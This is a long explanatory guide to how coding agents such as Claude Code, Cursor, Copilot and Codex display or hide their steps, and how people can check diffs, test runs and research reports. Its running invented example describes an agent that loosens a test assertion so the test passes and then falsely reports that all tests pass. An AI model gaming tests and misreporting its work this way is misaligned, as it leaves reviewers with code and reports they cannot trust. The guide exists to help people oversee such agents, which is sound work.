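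Anthropic announced a screen reader mode in *Week 29 · July 13–17, 2026*. A user starts it with `claude --ax-screen-reader` in version 2.1.181 or later. The mode replaces boxes, animations and redrawn areas with plain lines in order. Anthropic says each message begins with a label for its type, such as a reply, tool activity or an error, so a user can search for it in the terminal. Diffs become lines marked with plus and minus signs. The cursor stays where the user is typing, which addresses Hinderer's complaint. A bell sounds when Claude finishes a reply, needs an answer, or completes a tool call that took more than five seconds.

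The mode doesn't start automatically when a screen reader is running. Anthropic also doesn't say in its description whether the tool activity lines name the files, which was the subject of the original complaint. It is worth trying the mode with `--verbose` on a small task before relying on it.

### What else the screen hides or shows

The display has kept changing since the February argument, so instructions from the spring can already be wrong. The dates below come from Anthropic's changelog, weekly notes and reference pages.

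| Date in 2026 | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March–3 April | 2.1.86–2.1.91 | Thinking summaries are off by default |
| 6–10 April | 2.1.92–2.1.101 | Focus view appears, on Ctrl+O |
| 15 April | 2.1.110 | Ctrl+O switches only between the normal view and the detailed transcript; `/focus` controls focus view |
| 17 April | 2.1.113 | Multi-line commands that begin with a comment appear in full |
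| By May | | Calls to outside services collapse to one line |
| 13–17 July | 2.1.207–2.1.212 | The collapsed tool line shows the elapsed time |

**Thinking summaries.** Before it acts, a model can write out reasoning about the task. Claude Code used to show a summary of this reasoning, but Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026) lists the summaries as off by default in interactive sessions. Cherny explained in a separate reply that most people don't look at the thinking and that responses are faster without summaries. He stressed that the model's reasoning does not change. Some developers did read the summaries, including one who had often seen the model decide that it needed to examine several things and then not examine them, which was a cue to step in. In May, Futurism reported that developers at workshops in London had also noticed the missing text.

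A user can restore the summaries by setting `showThinkingSummaries: true` in the settings file. Doing this before a run is safer, because there may be no summary to open later if Claude Code never requested one, whereas a collapsed file read can still be opened.

**Outside services.** Claude Code can work with services such as Slack through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to other software. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, several MCP calls collapse into a line like "Called slack 3 times", which Ctrl+O expands. This line is less informative than "Read 3 files" because it doesn't name the type of action, so three searches of a channel could look the same as three messages posted to it.

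Anthropic introduced **focus view** in the week of 6 April. It shows the user's last prompt, a one-line summary of the tool calls with the number of lines added and removed, and the final answer. This is the second of the five levels of detail. In the invoice example, the summary would count the loosened test as one line added and one removed, the same as a genuine correction.

Focus view also affects what the model writes. Anthropic noted on 10 April that Claude now writes more self-contained summaries in this view, because the user sees only its final message. The user therefore relies almost entirely on that message, and a later section discusses whether it can be trusted. Focus view stays on in later sessions until the user runs `/focus` again, so someone who turned it on for a trivial task may still be using it for a risky one.

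**Fullscreen rendering** is the later name for the flicker-free display that Anthropic released in version 2.1.89. It is the closest Claude Code has come to letting users open one step at a time. Anthropic still calls it a research preview in its November 2026 documentation. Claude Code starts in this display on some setups but not all. The command `/tui` shows which display is running, and `/tui fullscreen` switches to fullscreen rendering.

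In fullscreen, a user can click a collapsed tool result to open the call and its full output together, and click again to close them. `/diff` opens a panel beside the conversation that collects the agent's changes as it works. The program draws only the visible messages, so memory use no longer keeps growing during a long conversation. This removes much of the earlier technical reason for limiting what a user can open.

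Fullscreen mode makes old output harder to search. The terminal's own search can't find the conversation because Claude Code keeps it in a separate screen area. The user has to press Ctrl+O and then either `[`, which prints the whole conversation into the terminal with all tool output expanded, or `v`, which opens it in a text editor.

The change of 17 April closed a security hole by making the transcript show multi-line commands in full when the first line is a comment. If a display showed only the first line, a command could begin with "# run the tests" and upload a file on the next line without the user seeing it. Anthropic called this a way of spoofing the interface. On 30 October, Anthropic (2026) applied a similar principle to approvals. Users can no longer approve a call from the list of recently blocked calls unless they can read it in full, even if the only obstacle is a short terminal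 window.

What a user sees also depends on the device. With Remote Control, a user can follow a terminal session from a phone or browser. Since version 2.1.251, the remote screen has shown the tool calls and results of foreground subagents live. But subagents run in the background by default, and the remote screen shows only a status for those.

### Which view to use, and when

A user doesn't need to watch all of the agent's work at the same level of detail. The following steps suit a task where a wrong approach would waste a lot of time, such as a fix in a large or unfamiliar codebase.

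1. **Before the run**, start Claude Code with `--verbose` so that file reads show their paths. If the model's reasoning will matter, turn on thinking summaries as well.
2. **In the first seconds**, read only the paths. Ask whether a colleague who knew the code would have started there. If not, press Esc and name the right file. Claude keeps the work it has done so far. In the transcript viewer, Esc closes the viewer, so it takes a second press to stop the agent.
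3. **During the run**, stay in the normal view and look for surprises: an edit to a test, a file outside the part of the code in question, a call to a service that can send messages. Click the line to open it in fullscreen, or press Ctrl+O elsewhere. Read permission requests in full, because they come before the action.
4. **At the end**, compare the closing message with the record. Press Ctrl+O, then Ctrl+E to show all content. In fullscreen, `v` opens the conversation in an editor, where it is easy to search. The command `/tasks` lists the subagents that have finished, and the user can reopen them from there.

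In the invoice example, a user could search for `pytest` at this last step and find both test runs in seconds, without scrolling through the text of 14 files.

If the agent changes direction and a short message can't steer it back, the user can press Esc twice to restore the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. This reduces the harm from noticing a problem late, but it can't undo a message the agent has already sent to a Slack channel.

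Focus view suits work that the user can check without the trace, such as a change to a button's wording. It also suits rereading a finished task after someone has reviewed the changes. It is a poor choice for the first seconds of a run, when the user needs to know which files the agent has chosen.

### Codex CLI and Qwen Code

Qwen Code handles the same problem with the compact setting described in the first section. That setting works in the current view, while Claude Code's Ctrl+O opens a separate transcript view.

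An in-place switch shows what a collapsed line hides next to the steps around it, but it also opens every other group, which pushes the line up or down the screen. One developer complained to Cherny that it was hard to keep their place in Claude Code when switching to verbose mode to look up one output. A separate transcript is better for a long search from beginning to end, and it can have its own keys for jumping between prompts. When the question is about one step, a user in Claude Code's fullscreen mode can click that result to see it without opening the other groups or losing their place.

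Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal program, came up in the February discussion only in connection with having its output read aloud. A developer who had built audio support for Claude Code told Cherny that both programs repeated the same text, possibly because they redraw the screen. With Codex, the developer also heard symbols and what sounded like window decorations. The developer had found Claude Code slightly better until it stopped showing the paths.

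## How much Cursor and GitHub Copilot show in the editor, and how to change it

Cursor and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) are code editors, so a user can follow the agent in the same window as the files it changes. Cursor has its own agent, and GitHub Copilot's agent mode runs inside VS Code.

Opening a collapsed step in a terminal often means moving to another view. An editor can expand the row in place, turn a file path into a link, and show a diff or a terminal in a panel beside the conversation. In the invoice example, this makes it easier to recognise the wrong module, as long as the row gives the file's path. The user can open `date_format.py` from the row, notice a comment that marks it as retired, and search the project for code that still imports it.

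Cursor's side panel can hold files, changes and terminals, and any of these can fill the whole working area, according to *Full-screen Tabs and Compact Chats*, the version 3.4 notes. A floating prompt bar then replaces the agent chat, so the user reads the file without seeing the trace.

Long conversations can slow down editors as well as terminals, so collapsing long results has a practical use in both. The Japanese trade press article *VS Codeの新規セッションで「ハーネス」がデフォルトに 複数AIモデルを競わせる新機能も*, from @IT, reports that opening a chat with about 1,150 requests could freeze the VS Code window for 28.3 seconds. Version 1.143, released in October 2026, cut this to 0.6 seconds in tests on a Mac. By version 1.145, VS Code drew the terminal output of old tool calls only when the user revealed it.

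### Cursor's density settings

Cursor first offered a shorter trace as an option. In August 2025, Cursor (2025) added a compact chat mode that hid tool icons and collapsed diffs, and users had to turn it on themselves. With version 3.4, Cursor introduced three levels of detail for tool calls:

- Compact shows concise results with few traces of the tool calls.
- Balanced adds the intermediate steps that Cursor counts as important.
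- Detailed gives "near-complete step-by-step context".

The Conversation Density setting is under Cursor Settings → General → Layout. Cursor did not name the default in its announcement, so anyone who relies on the trace should check the setting before a run.

In July 2026, a user called rsb updated Cursor to version 3.10.20 with the density set to Detailed, and found the agent's tool calls collapsed into a line that showed only the word "Explored" and a number of tools. rsb reported this as a bug on Cursor's forum, in *New version hides agent tool call details in defiance of setting*. Cursor's staff replied that the setting was working but controlled less than rsb expected. Detailed shows file edits and terminal commands inline instead of in groups. File reads, text searches, directory listings, web searches and page fetches stay under "Explored" at every density until the user clicks. The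 staff noted that the release notes had promised "near-complete" context, not that everything would be expanded.

Cursor also folds calls to outside services through MCP into "Explored", at every density. The staff first said these calls had their own rows, but rsb had seen otherwise and the staff later agreed. They mentioned no exception for calls that change something, so "Explored 5 tools" could include one that altered data outside the project, even though "Explored" suggests the agent only looked. Claude Code at least names the service, as in "Called slack 3 times".

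When the agent finishes its turn, Cursor also collapses the work into a section headed "Worked for", followed by the time taken. The density setting does not control this. After replying in the chat, one user, Adnan_Boz, noticed the sections collapsing. In a long conversation, they had to find and open each section to see what had changed. Another user, rsb, described hundreds of lines of thinking and output hidden behind one of these headings.

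The Detailed setting is therefore most useful to someone who watches the run. A user who comes back at the end finds even the edits and commands collapsed, at every density setting. Cursor later announced a fix for version 3.27, but only for interactive widgets that MCP tools display in the chat.

Cursor's staff had treated a similar loss of file names as a fault six months earlier. In January 2026, a user reported that version 2.3 showed "Reading" with the file name during a call, but only "Read" afterward (*In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*). The staff called this a regression in the interface and passed it on to be fixed. The July version leaves the names out of the default view by design, but the user can open the group.

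As of July, Cursor had no setting to keep the groups under "Explored" open. Users had already asked for one, and the staff said they would record rsb's case as a feature request. rsb also had to open a group several times, level by level, before the calls appeared. A Cursor user who wants to see all 34 calls of the invoice run in order has to open every group this way. Nothing in the exchange suggests that Cursor deletes the steps.

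### Copilot's view modes

VS Code has moved to weekly stable releases, as GitHub (2026) explains in its notes for April, so a guide to its chat view can go out of date within days. The main control arrived on 4 November 2026 in Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.145*. It is called View Mode, and a user finds it in the Chat view's More Actions menu. Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's text, describes the choices:

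| View mode | What the chat shows |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Reasoning and tool calls in collapsed sections between blocks of the agent's text |
| Compact (default) | Tool calls in preview while they run, then one summary row for each completed group |
| Verbose | Every tool call expanded, with no scrolling limit inside a group |

The default described above is for VS Code 1.145 and may have changed since. Microsoft labels View Mode experimental and had released three more versions of VS Code by 25 November, according to its *VS Code Blog* (2026).

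A user can change Copilot's mode without starting a new chat, so someone who suspects a fault can switch to Verbose, look for it, and switch back. The change affects only the display, whereas focus view in Claude Code also affects what the model writes.

The names are easy to misread. "Compact" is the shortest view in Cursor but the middle one in Copilot. VS Code also has a setting called `chat.verbose`, which adds timestamps to the chat and doesn't affect tool calls.

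Two older settings control how VS Code groups tool calls and thinking. The defaults here come from Microsoft's *AI settings reference* as it stood in August 2026:

- `chat.agent.thinking.collapsedTools` was set to `always`, which puts tool calls in collapsible groups. With `withThinking`, VS Code groups them only when there is thinking to group them with, and with `off` it keeps them separate.
- `chat.agent.thinkingStyle` was set to `fixedScrolling`, which runs the model's thinking through a panel of fixed height. The text scrolls by itself, so a user who wants to read it has to expand the panel. The other values collapse the thinking from the start, or show it first and collapse it once other content appears.

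In November, Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* still described tool details as collapsed by default. Anyone who changed these settings before View Mode existed should run a short task to see how they work together.

### What the user can open on each call

Clicking a tool summary in Copilot's chat opens the call and its output. If a call needs approval, the user can expand its details and read the inputs before allowing it. The user can't edit the inputs of an ordinary or terminal call there, so the user corrects a wrong path by rejecting the call and telling the agent what to change.

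VS Code may also put a badge on a terminal command, rating it as safe, needing caution or needing careful review. The badge was on by default in August 2026. It can alert users to commands they should read more closely, but because a model generates it, it is never a reason to leave a command unread.

How a user reads a command's output depends on the harness, the program that runs the agent's loop and executes its tool calls. The Copilot harness, which @IT reports became the default for new sessions in October 2026, runs commands through a built-in shell tool and shows the results in the chat. The older Local harness has a Show Output button beside each command and a Show Terminal button that opens the full output in VS Code's terminal. Microsoft plans to remove the Local harness in February 2027, so instructions that mention Show Terminal may not apply to new sessions.

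The model may also receive less output than a command printed. The setting `chat.tools.compressOutput.enabled`, which was off by default in August, shortens large terminal output before VS Code sends it to the model. It removes installation progress and changes to lockfiles, which record the exact versions of the packages a project uses. When the setting is on, a user who finds a warning in the terminal can't assume that the model received it.

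Copilot shows edits in more detail than reads. GitHub added diffs inside the chat in the releases of April and early May 2026. In October, Microsoft added a working set to Copilot harness sessions. This list of files with edits the user has not yet reviewed sits above the chat input, and it was on by default in the editor window as of 4 November.

Choosing Keep marks a file as reviewed and removes it from the list, but leaves the change on disk. If the agent edits the file again, the file returns to the list. In the invoice run, after the agent has loosened the assertion, a user might choose Keep for the test file without reading the diff. The file would then be missing from the list at the end, unless the agent had edited it again.

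In Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), an earlier list of changed files was collapsed by default, showing only how many files had changed and how many lines had been added or removed.

In August 2026, VS Code opened each subagent's chat in a separate editor by default instead of showing the subagent's full activity in the parent chat. By late November, Microsoft's *Manage agent sessions in VS Code* directed users to view these read-only chats in the Agents window, a separate window for managing sessions. The parent chat may omit a subagent's steps even in verbose mode, so a user who needs them may have to open the subagent's chat.

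### The Agent Debug Log during a run

VS Code's Agent Debug Logs panel has a more detailed record than the chat, but it only captures events that occur after the user enables `chat.agentHost.agentDebugLog.enabled`, as Microsoft's *Debug chat interactions* explains. The Local harness uses a different setting, `github.copilot.chat.agentDebugLog.fileLogging.enabled`, which was off by default in August. Microsoft still described the panel as a preview in November.

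To open it, the user selects Show Agent Debug Logs from the "..." menu in the Chat view. The panel has several views:

- **Logs** lists the events in order, each with a time, a type and a short description. Opening a tool call shows its input and output. The user can filter the list to tool calls or errors, and can group the events by subagent.
- **Summary** gives totals for the session, including tool calls, tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), errors and duration.
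- **Agent Flow Chart** draws the sequence of work between the agent and its subagents, and the user can select a point in the chart to inspect that event.

The Logs view is the one to use for the invoice example. Microsoft's *Debugging agent work* recommends it for checking that an agent read a file before editing it, or ran tests after making changes. The second check would expose the false claim about the tests, because the flat list, filtered to tool calls, would show an edit after the last full test run. The list would also show the path of the retired module and the text of the edit to the test.

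The Summary view and the error filter would not help here, because all 34 calls succeeded.

Without a filter, the log is harder to read than the chat because it mixes the 34 tool calls with many other events, including requests to the model and the loading of instructions, agents, hooks and skills. The Chat Debug view, a neighbouring panel, shows the exact text sent to the model, including tool results. A user can check there whether the model had the right file contents when it wrote a function.

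Instead of reading the log, users can type `/troubleshoot` and a question, and the model answers from the captured events. One of Microsoft's examples asks why the agent made an unexpected edit. This can locate an event quickly, but the model's answer may be wrong, so the user should open the event and check it. The logs may also contain source code and other sensitive material, which is a risk when exporting one for a colleague.

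### The live views compared

The table covers these displays and those of the terminal programs from the previous section. The Claude Code column describes its normal view. The Cursor column assumes version 3.10.20 with density set to Detailed, the setting that shows the most, and the Copilot column assumes VS Code 1.145 in Compact mode. The Codex CLI column lists what Codex's core program can send to the terminal, so the user may see less.

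| Step | Claude Code | Codex CLI (data available) | Cursor | Copilot in VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File names read | Count after the call ends; `--verbose` adds paths | In the command, if the agent reads with one | Under "Explored"; click to open | Preview during the call, then a summary row; click to open |
| Search patterns | Count; Ctrl+O for details | In the command, if the agent searches with one | Under "Explored"; click to open | Preview, then a summary row; click to open |
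| Commands | Shown; Ctrl+O for the transcript | Each command | Inline until the turn ends, then under "Worked for" | Preview, then a summary row; click to open |
| Command output | Long results collapsed; Ctrl+O, or click in fullscreen | Arrives in pieces, then complete | With the command; the density setting guarantees no set amount | Click the call to open |
| Edits | Shown; `/diff` collects them in fullscreen | Combined diff of all changes | Inline until the turn ends, then under "Worked for" | Diffs in chat, and files in the working set |
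| Thinking | Summaries off; a setting restores them for later runs | Depends on the client | Under "Worked for" after the turn | Collapsible section; click to open |
| Subagents' steps | Separate from the main conversation; `/tasks` reopens finished ones | Depends on the client | Outside the density setting | Separate chats; open in the Agents window |

In these views, the fault users are most likely to miss is the agent reading the wrong module. Claude Code and Copilot can show the module's name while the agent reads it, but that helps only someone who is watching at call 9. Cursor collapses all 14 reads, the 6 searches and the 2 page fetches under "Explored", which is 22 of the 34 calls.

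The test whose assertion the agent loosened is easier to find, because the user doesn't have to search through the file reads. Claude Code's normal view and Cursor's Detailed setting both show that the agent edited a test. In Copilot, the user can open the file from the working set or read the diff in the chat.

Cursor's folding helps a user check the claim that all tests pass, but only during the run. With the reads and searches folded, the five edits and seven commands appear close together, and the user can see that an edit follows the last full test run. When the turn ends, Cursor folds them all under "Worked for". Claude Code's normal view also keeps edits and commands in order. A Copilot user in Compact mode has to open the summary rows to compare the two `pytest` commands, or switch to Verbose.

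Codex CLI's terminal program receives the commands and the diff, so it has the information to show the loosened test and the order of the test runs. Whether it shows them by default can change with the version. A user can check with a short trial like the one for Claude Code, adding an edit and two different test commands.

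## Checking a code change from the diff, the file list and the test output

The code change is usually the easiest part of a finished coding run to see. Most of the displays described so far collapse file reads but leave edits visible, though Cursor also collapses edits when a turn ends. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, a finished task in Codex's cloud version shows the agent's answer and a diff of the files it changed.

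It makes sense to leave the diff open because a program generates it by comparing the files before and after, so it shows exactly what changed, whatever the agent writes about it. Its length also depends on the size of the change, not on the number of steps. The invoice run takes 34 tool calls, but its diff could fit on half a screen.

Diffs also suit the way programmers already check each other's work. On GitHub, someone who wants to change a project opens a pull request, which contains a description, a list of changed files and the diff. Colleagues comment on individual lines, and then someone merges or rejects the change. Agents can open pull requests too, and reviewers see them in the same form.

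### What to read, and in what order

The file list comes first because it takes seconds to read and tells the reviewer where to look in the diff. Suppose the five edits in the invoice run touched two files:

```
importer/importer.py      +9  -4
tests/test_importer.py    +1  -1
```

The first file is expected, since the task was to fix the importer. The second deserves a closer look because the agent has changed a test of its own work. So do configuration files, because one line in the test settings can exclude tests from every later run. A missing file can also be a clue, for example if the reader expected the repair to be in `date_formats.py` and the list doesn't include it.

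The Codex app's review pane shows the state of the project in Git, the program that records the project's history, so it includes the user's uncommitted changes as well as the agent's (OpenAI's *Review*). The user can narrow it to the agent's last turn. But if the agent loosened the test in one turn and adjusted a comment in the next, the narrower view would show only the change to the comment.

In the diff, the changed tests come before the rest of the code, because the test output means little if the tests are weak. Here the whole change is one line:

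```
 def test_british_date():
-    assert parse("03/04/2025") == date(2025, 4, 3)
+    assert isinstance(parse("03/04/2025"), date)
```

The new line would accept even 4 March, the wrong date the user reported. Removed lines are worth reading as closely as added ones, because the new line looks harmless without the line it replaced.

The last thing to read is the final test command, with its output and its place in the run. The numbers of tests below are invented:

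```
26  Edit   tests/test_importer.py
30  Run    pytest                           212 passed
33  Edit   importer/importer.py
34  Run    pytest tests/test_importer.py      9 passed
```

The final command ran 9 of the project's 212 tests. The full run in row 30 came before the last edit but after the edit in row 26, so one of its 212 passes comes from the test with the loosened assertion.

The reviewer needs the full command as well as the result. In most shells, `pytest || true` reports success even if tests fail, and piping the output through `tail` keeps only the last lines.

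The reviewer can settle most of this without the trace by restoring the old test file and running the whole suite. If the work started from a branch called `main`, the command to restore the file is `git restore --source=main tests/test_importer.py`. The command overwrites the agent's version, so it is best to run it in a separate copy of the repository. Many projects also run their tests on a server whenever a pull request changes. Those runs show whether the final code passes the tests, but they would not catch the loosened assertion, because it would pass there too.

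### What the diff leaves out

| Missing from the diff | In the invoice run | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Files the agent never read | It never opened `date_formats.py` | Paths of the file reads |
| Effects outside the repository (the project's files and their history) | Any of the 7 commands could have changed a database | The commands in full |
| Alternatives the agent rejected | An edit that it later undid leaves no line | The edits in order, and the model's reasoning if the product shows it |
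| Whether the tests ran on the final code | An edit follows the last full run | The order of edits and commands, or a new test run |

The diff may still show signs that the agent read the wrong module. If the repair imports `date_format.py`, the name appears in an added line and a reviewer can look it up. If the agent only copied the old module's logic, the added lines look like ordinary date code, and only a reviewer who knows the project well would notice that they follow the wrong rules.

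A diff compares only two points in time, so it omits edits that the agent made and then undid. Hutter and Pradel (2026) note in *AgentStepper* that agents typically work on a local copy and transfer their changes only when they consider the run successful. The user then gets either the final version or nothing.

How much the diff misses also depends on what the agent could access. When OpenAI launched Codex's cloud version, it turned off internet access while the agent worked, so a command couldn't post a message or change a remote database. Internet access is still off by default, but users can now turn it on. An agent with access to a developer's own machine and accounts can do more that never appears in a diff. The file list can also omit files that Git is set to ignore, such as local settings with passwords.

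### How people review agent-written changes

Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests from five coding agents on GitHub. The full set has 932,791 pull requests, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Many studies use a smaller set of 33,596 from projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Codex accounts for 21,799 of these and Claude Code for only 459, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). An average over the smaller set therefore mostly reflects Codex in 2025.

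In projects with at least 500 stars, maintainers merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests, or 61% (*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026)). The first AIDev paper, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), compared agent pull requests with 6,628 others from the same popular projects. Projects accepted the agents' work less often, according to a summary of earlier research in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). That paper also describes a study by other researchers in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human ones from the same authors and projects. Such comparisons are hard to make. *VeeReview* found no suitable human pull request in the same project for 2,194 of the 3,760 agent ones it sampled.

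*Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study in which larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent examined. This may be because large diffs take too much effort to check, but larger changes also have more room for faults.

Acceptance rates are a poor measure of how well people find errors, because a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that someone read the diff and found one. In one study that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites, most rejected pull requests were closed without a comment on any line. In another, common reasons for rejection included reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicated work, and failing builds or tests. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) tried to exclude unreviewed work by requiring a review or comment from someone other than the creator. It also required that pull requests be closed and licences be permissive, and the three rules together left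 7,156 of the 33,596 pull requests.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) measures review time from the opening of a pull request to its merge or closure, which includes any days when nobody looked at it. None of these studies timed people reading a diff.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what happens when the amount of code grows. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a single company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. To estimate the effect of AI tools, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using the tools, and compared this with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

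| | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

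The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request was also nearly twice as long. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Among pull requests that a human reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%.

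He et al. found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments, but not more rounds of revision. The paper cites other studies in which agent pull requests merged faster. The results need not conflict, since those studies covered different projects and used different measures.

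The company's review figures are weaker evidence about cause than its output figures because they follow one organisation over time, with no comparison group. An approval without comments does not prove that the review was careless, since someone can read a small diff closely and have nothing to add.

Lighter review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden decline, but note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They could also easily miss a loosened test, because nobody has a reason to undo it until a wrong invoice goes out.

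Automated review took over much of the work at that company. OpenAI sells such a reviewer, Codex, and its *Codex Manual* says that Codex reviews every pull request at OpenAI. But OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) recommended it as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for human reviewers.

### Codex's links to terminal output

When OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex in May 2025, users entered a prompt and got a diff back after 8 to 10 minutes, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes citations that link individual statements in the agent's closing message to evidence in the record of the run, which was meant to make the message easier to check.

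OpenAI published the instructions it gave the model, which let it cite lines in a file or in stored terminal output. For a pull request, the model had to cite files when it summarised the code changes and terminal output when it reported on testing. A picture from the launch shows the resulting display, with a passing test in a terminal panel above the summary and the diff. In a separate safety document, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had trained Codex to provide this evidence.

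This makes a claim such as "All tests pass" easier to check, because the user can go straight to the output without searching the log. But the model chooses what to cite. In the invoice run, it could link the claim to row 30, which shows 212 passing tests. That output would be real but wouldn't support the claim, because the citation format has no field for whether the code was edited after the tests ran.

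OpenAI's instructions required the model to run any checks a project listed in `AGENTS.md`, a file of guidance for agents, after all code changes. This is a good rule, but a model can fail to follow it, so the user still has to check that the tests ran after the last edit.

The instructions also required the citations to go in the final response to the user and not in the pull request's description. A colleague reviewing the change on GitHub would not find them there, despite having seen none of the run.

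In September 2025, OpenAI still said that Codex provided citations, terminal logs and test results with each task. Its later guidance gives this evidence less prominence. The sample instructions in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, written for the terminal program, call for file paths with an optional line number but include no format for linking to terminal output. If the user asks to see a command's output, the model should relay the important details or summarise the key lines. The *Codex Manual* suggests asking Codex to "report the commands and results", which also produces the model's own account of them.

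*Cloud environments* mentions only the answer and the diff at the end of a task, and the main picture on OpenAI's *Codex* product page shows progress details and a panel of changed files. The emphasis has moved from evidence for each statement to the changed files. This doesn't prove that OpenAI has removed the links from the cloud version, and the terminal program has other ways to show commands. OpenAI has not published figures on how often people opened the links, but in the study by Kim and colleagues, most people never opened a source.

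### Whether the diff and the tests are enough

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team has said that diffs and command output are what matter, and the case for that view is strong. A company will run the code, not the agent's trace, so a clumsy process does no harm if the result is right. Reviewers don't ask human colleagues which files they opened. A new test run is also better evidence than a record of an old one. Tools are making it easier to run code during review. GitHub, for example, has put the diff, a terminal and a browser side by side in its Copilot app.

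Reviewing an agent's change differs from reviewing a colleague's, though. A reviewer often knows how a colleague works and can ask why they chose a particular module. An agent can answer the same question, but the reviewer has to check that answer too. The reviewer also has to work out what is missing from the diff, which is difficult in unfamiliar code. In the invoice run, a careful reader of the diff would catch the loosened test, and rerunning the full suite would test the agent's claim about the suite. Both checks could miss the wrong module, although it appears in one row of the trace.

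Experiments offer little help in choosing between these views. Hutter and Pradel tested a tool that presents an agent's steps as a conversation and its intermediate edits as a history. Participants who used it found 60% of the bugs, compared with 17% for those who read raw logs. The two groups understood the runs about equally well (67% and 64%). The study had only twelve participants, who were looking for bugs in the agent program itself, and both groups could see the agent's steps. The result suggests that the layout of a trace matters, but not that reviewers of a code change need a trace. AIDev doesn't settle the question either, because its curated set records what reviewers see on GitHub, such as descriptions, comments and diffs, and the studies built on it don't compare reviewers with and without a trace.

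The diff and a new test run are a reasonable check when the reviewer knows the code, the agent did not change the relevant tests, and it worked in a container without network access. If any of these conditions fails, the reviewer should also look at the paths the agent read and the commands it ran. For the invoice run, this adds 21 short rows to the review and doesn't require reading the text of 14 files.

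## Checking a research report from its sources and activity panel

A research report has no earlier version to diff against. To check its statements, the reader has to open the web pages it cites and compare. The reader also has to consider what the agent missed, because a report can cite every source correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

An invented example shows both problems. A company with 40 employees asks a research agent for the cheapest invoicing service that handles British dates. The report recommends Service A at £6 per user per month over Service B at £8, with a link to each vendor's price page. But A's page lists £6 for the first year only and £11 after that. The agent also never looked for set-up fees, and A charges one of £2,000. With the fee, A costs £4,880 in the first year, compared with £3,840 for B. A reader who follows the link can find the price rise, but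 nothing in the report points to the fee.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that every key claim in such a report should link to the specific evidence for it, and that a log of actions is not enough. A log might show that the agent visited A's website, but the reader would still have to find the line about the price.

### What the products show

Some vendors describe their displays in much more detail than others. The table combines information from OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, as it stood in November 2026, Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* and *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, and Anthropic's *Use research on Claude*. The information about the two panels Gemini shows during a run comes from an older source, McHugh-Johnson's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research* (2025), so the panels' names may have changed.

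| Product | Before and during the run | Afterwards | Where a citation leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | A plan the user can edit, then live progress; the user can interrupt | Report with a "sources used" section and an activity history | To the source; OpenAI doesn't promise a passage |
| Gemini Deep Research | A plan the user can edit, then "Show thinking" and "Sites browsed" | Report, with a side panel of links when sources are available | To a web page, file, document or email; Google doesn't promise a passage |
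| Claude's research mode | An indicator that research is on; Anthropic describes no plan or live trace | Report with citations | Anthropic calls citations "easy-to-check" but doesn't say where they lead |

Perplexity also has a research mode, which runs dozens of searches, reads hundreds of sources and refines its plan based on what it finds, according to an unofficial copy of Perplexity's *What is Research mode?*. A user can ask a short trial question to see which of these steps stay visible and whether a citation opens at the right passage.

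The plan is the easiest place to notice that something is missing. In the invoicing example, a user who sees "compare monthly prices" can add "and set-up fees" in a few seconds, before the agent has done any work. Gemini usually takes 5 to 10 minutes to produce a report, so making the same correction afterwards means waiting again. OpenAI also lets the user limit a run to chosen websites. A report limited to the vendors' own sites is unlikely to mention customers' complaints.

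During the run, Gemini's "Sites browsed" only lists websites, while "Show thinking" also describes the agent's steps. Google says the thinking panel covers what the model has learnt so far and what it intends to do next. Cottrill Research's *Assessing Gemini Deep Research With 2.5 Pro* found that the panel also identified key search terms, which helps a reader who wants to repeat a search. A model writes the panel's text, and the next section examines whether such summaries are accurate.

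A link to a whole page leaves the reader to find the passage that supports the claim. On a long page, finding one figure can take longer than reading the claim, and the reader can't always tell whether the figure is missing or just hard to find. Linking to the passage itself is technically possible, since Anthropic offers developers a Citations API that returns the exact position of the cited text in a source document, as Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) note in *Cited but Not Verified*.

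Google also describes its source links cautiously. It says they may lead to content "related to parts of Gemini's response", which is a weaker claim than saying the content supports those parts.

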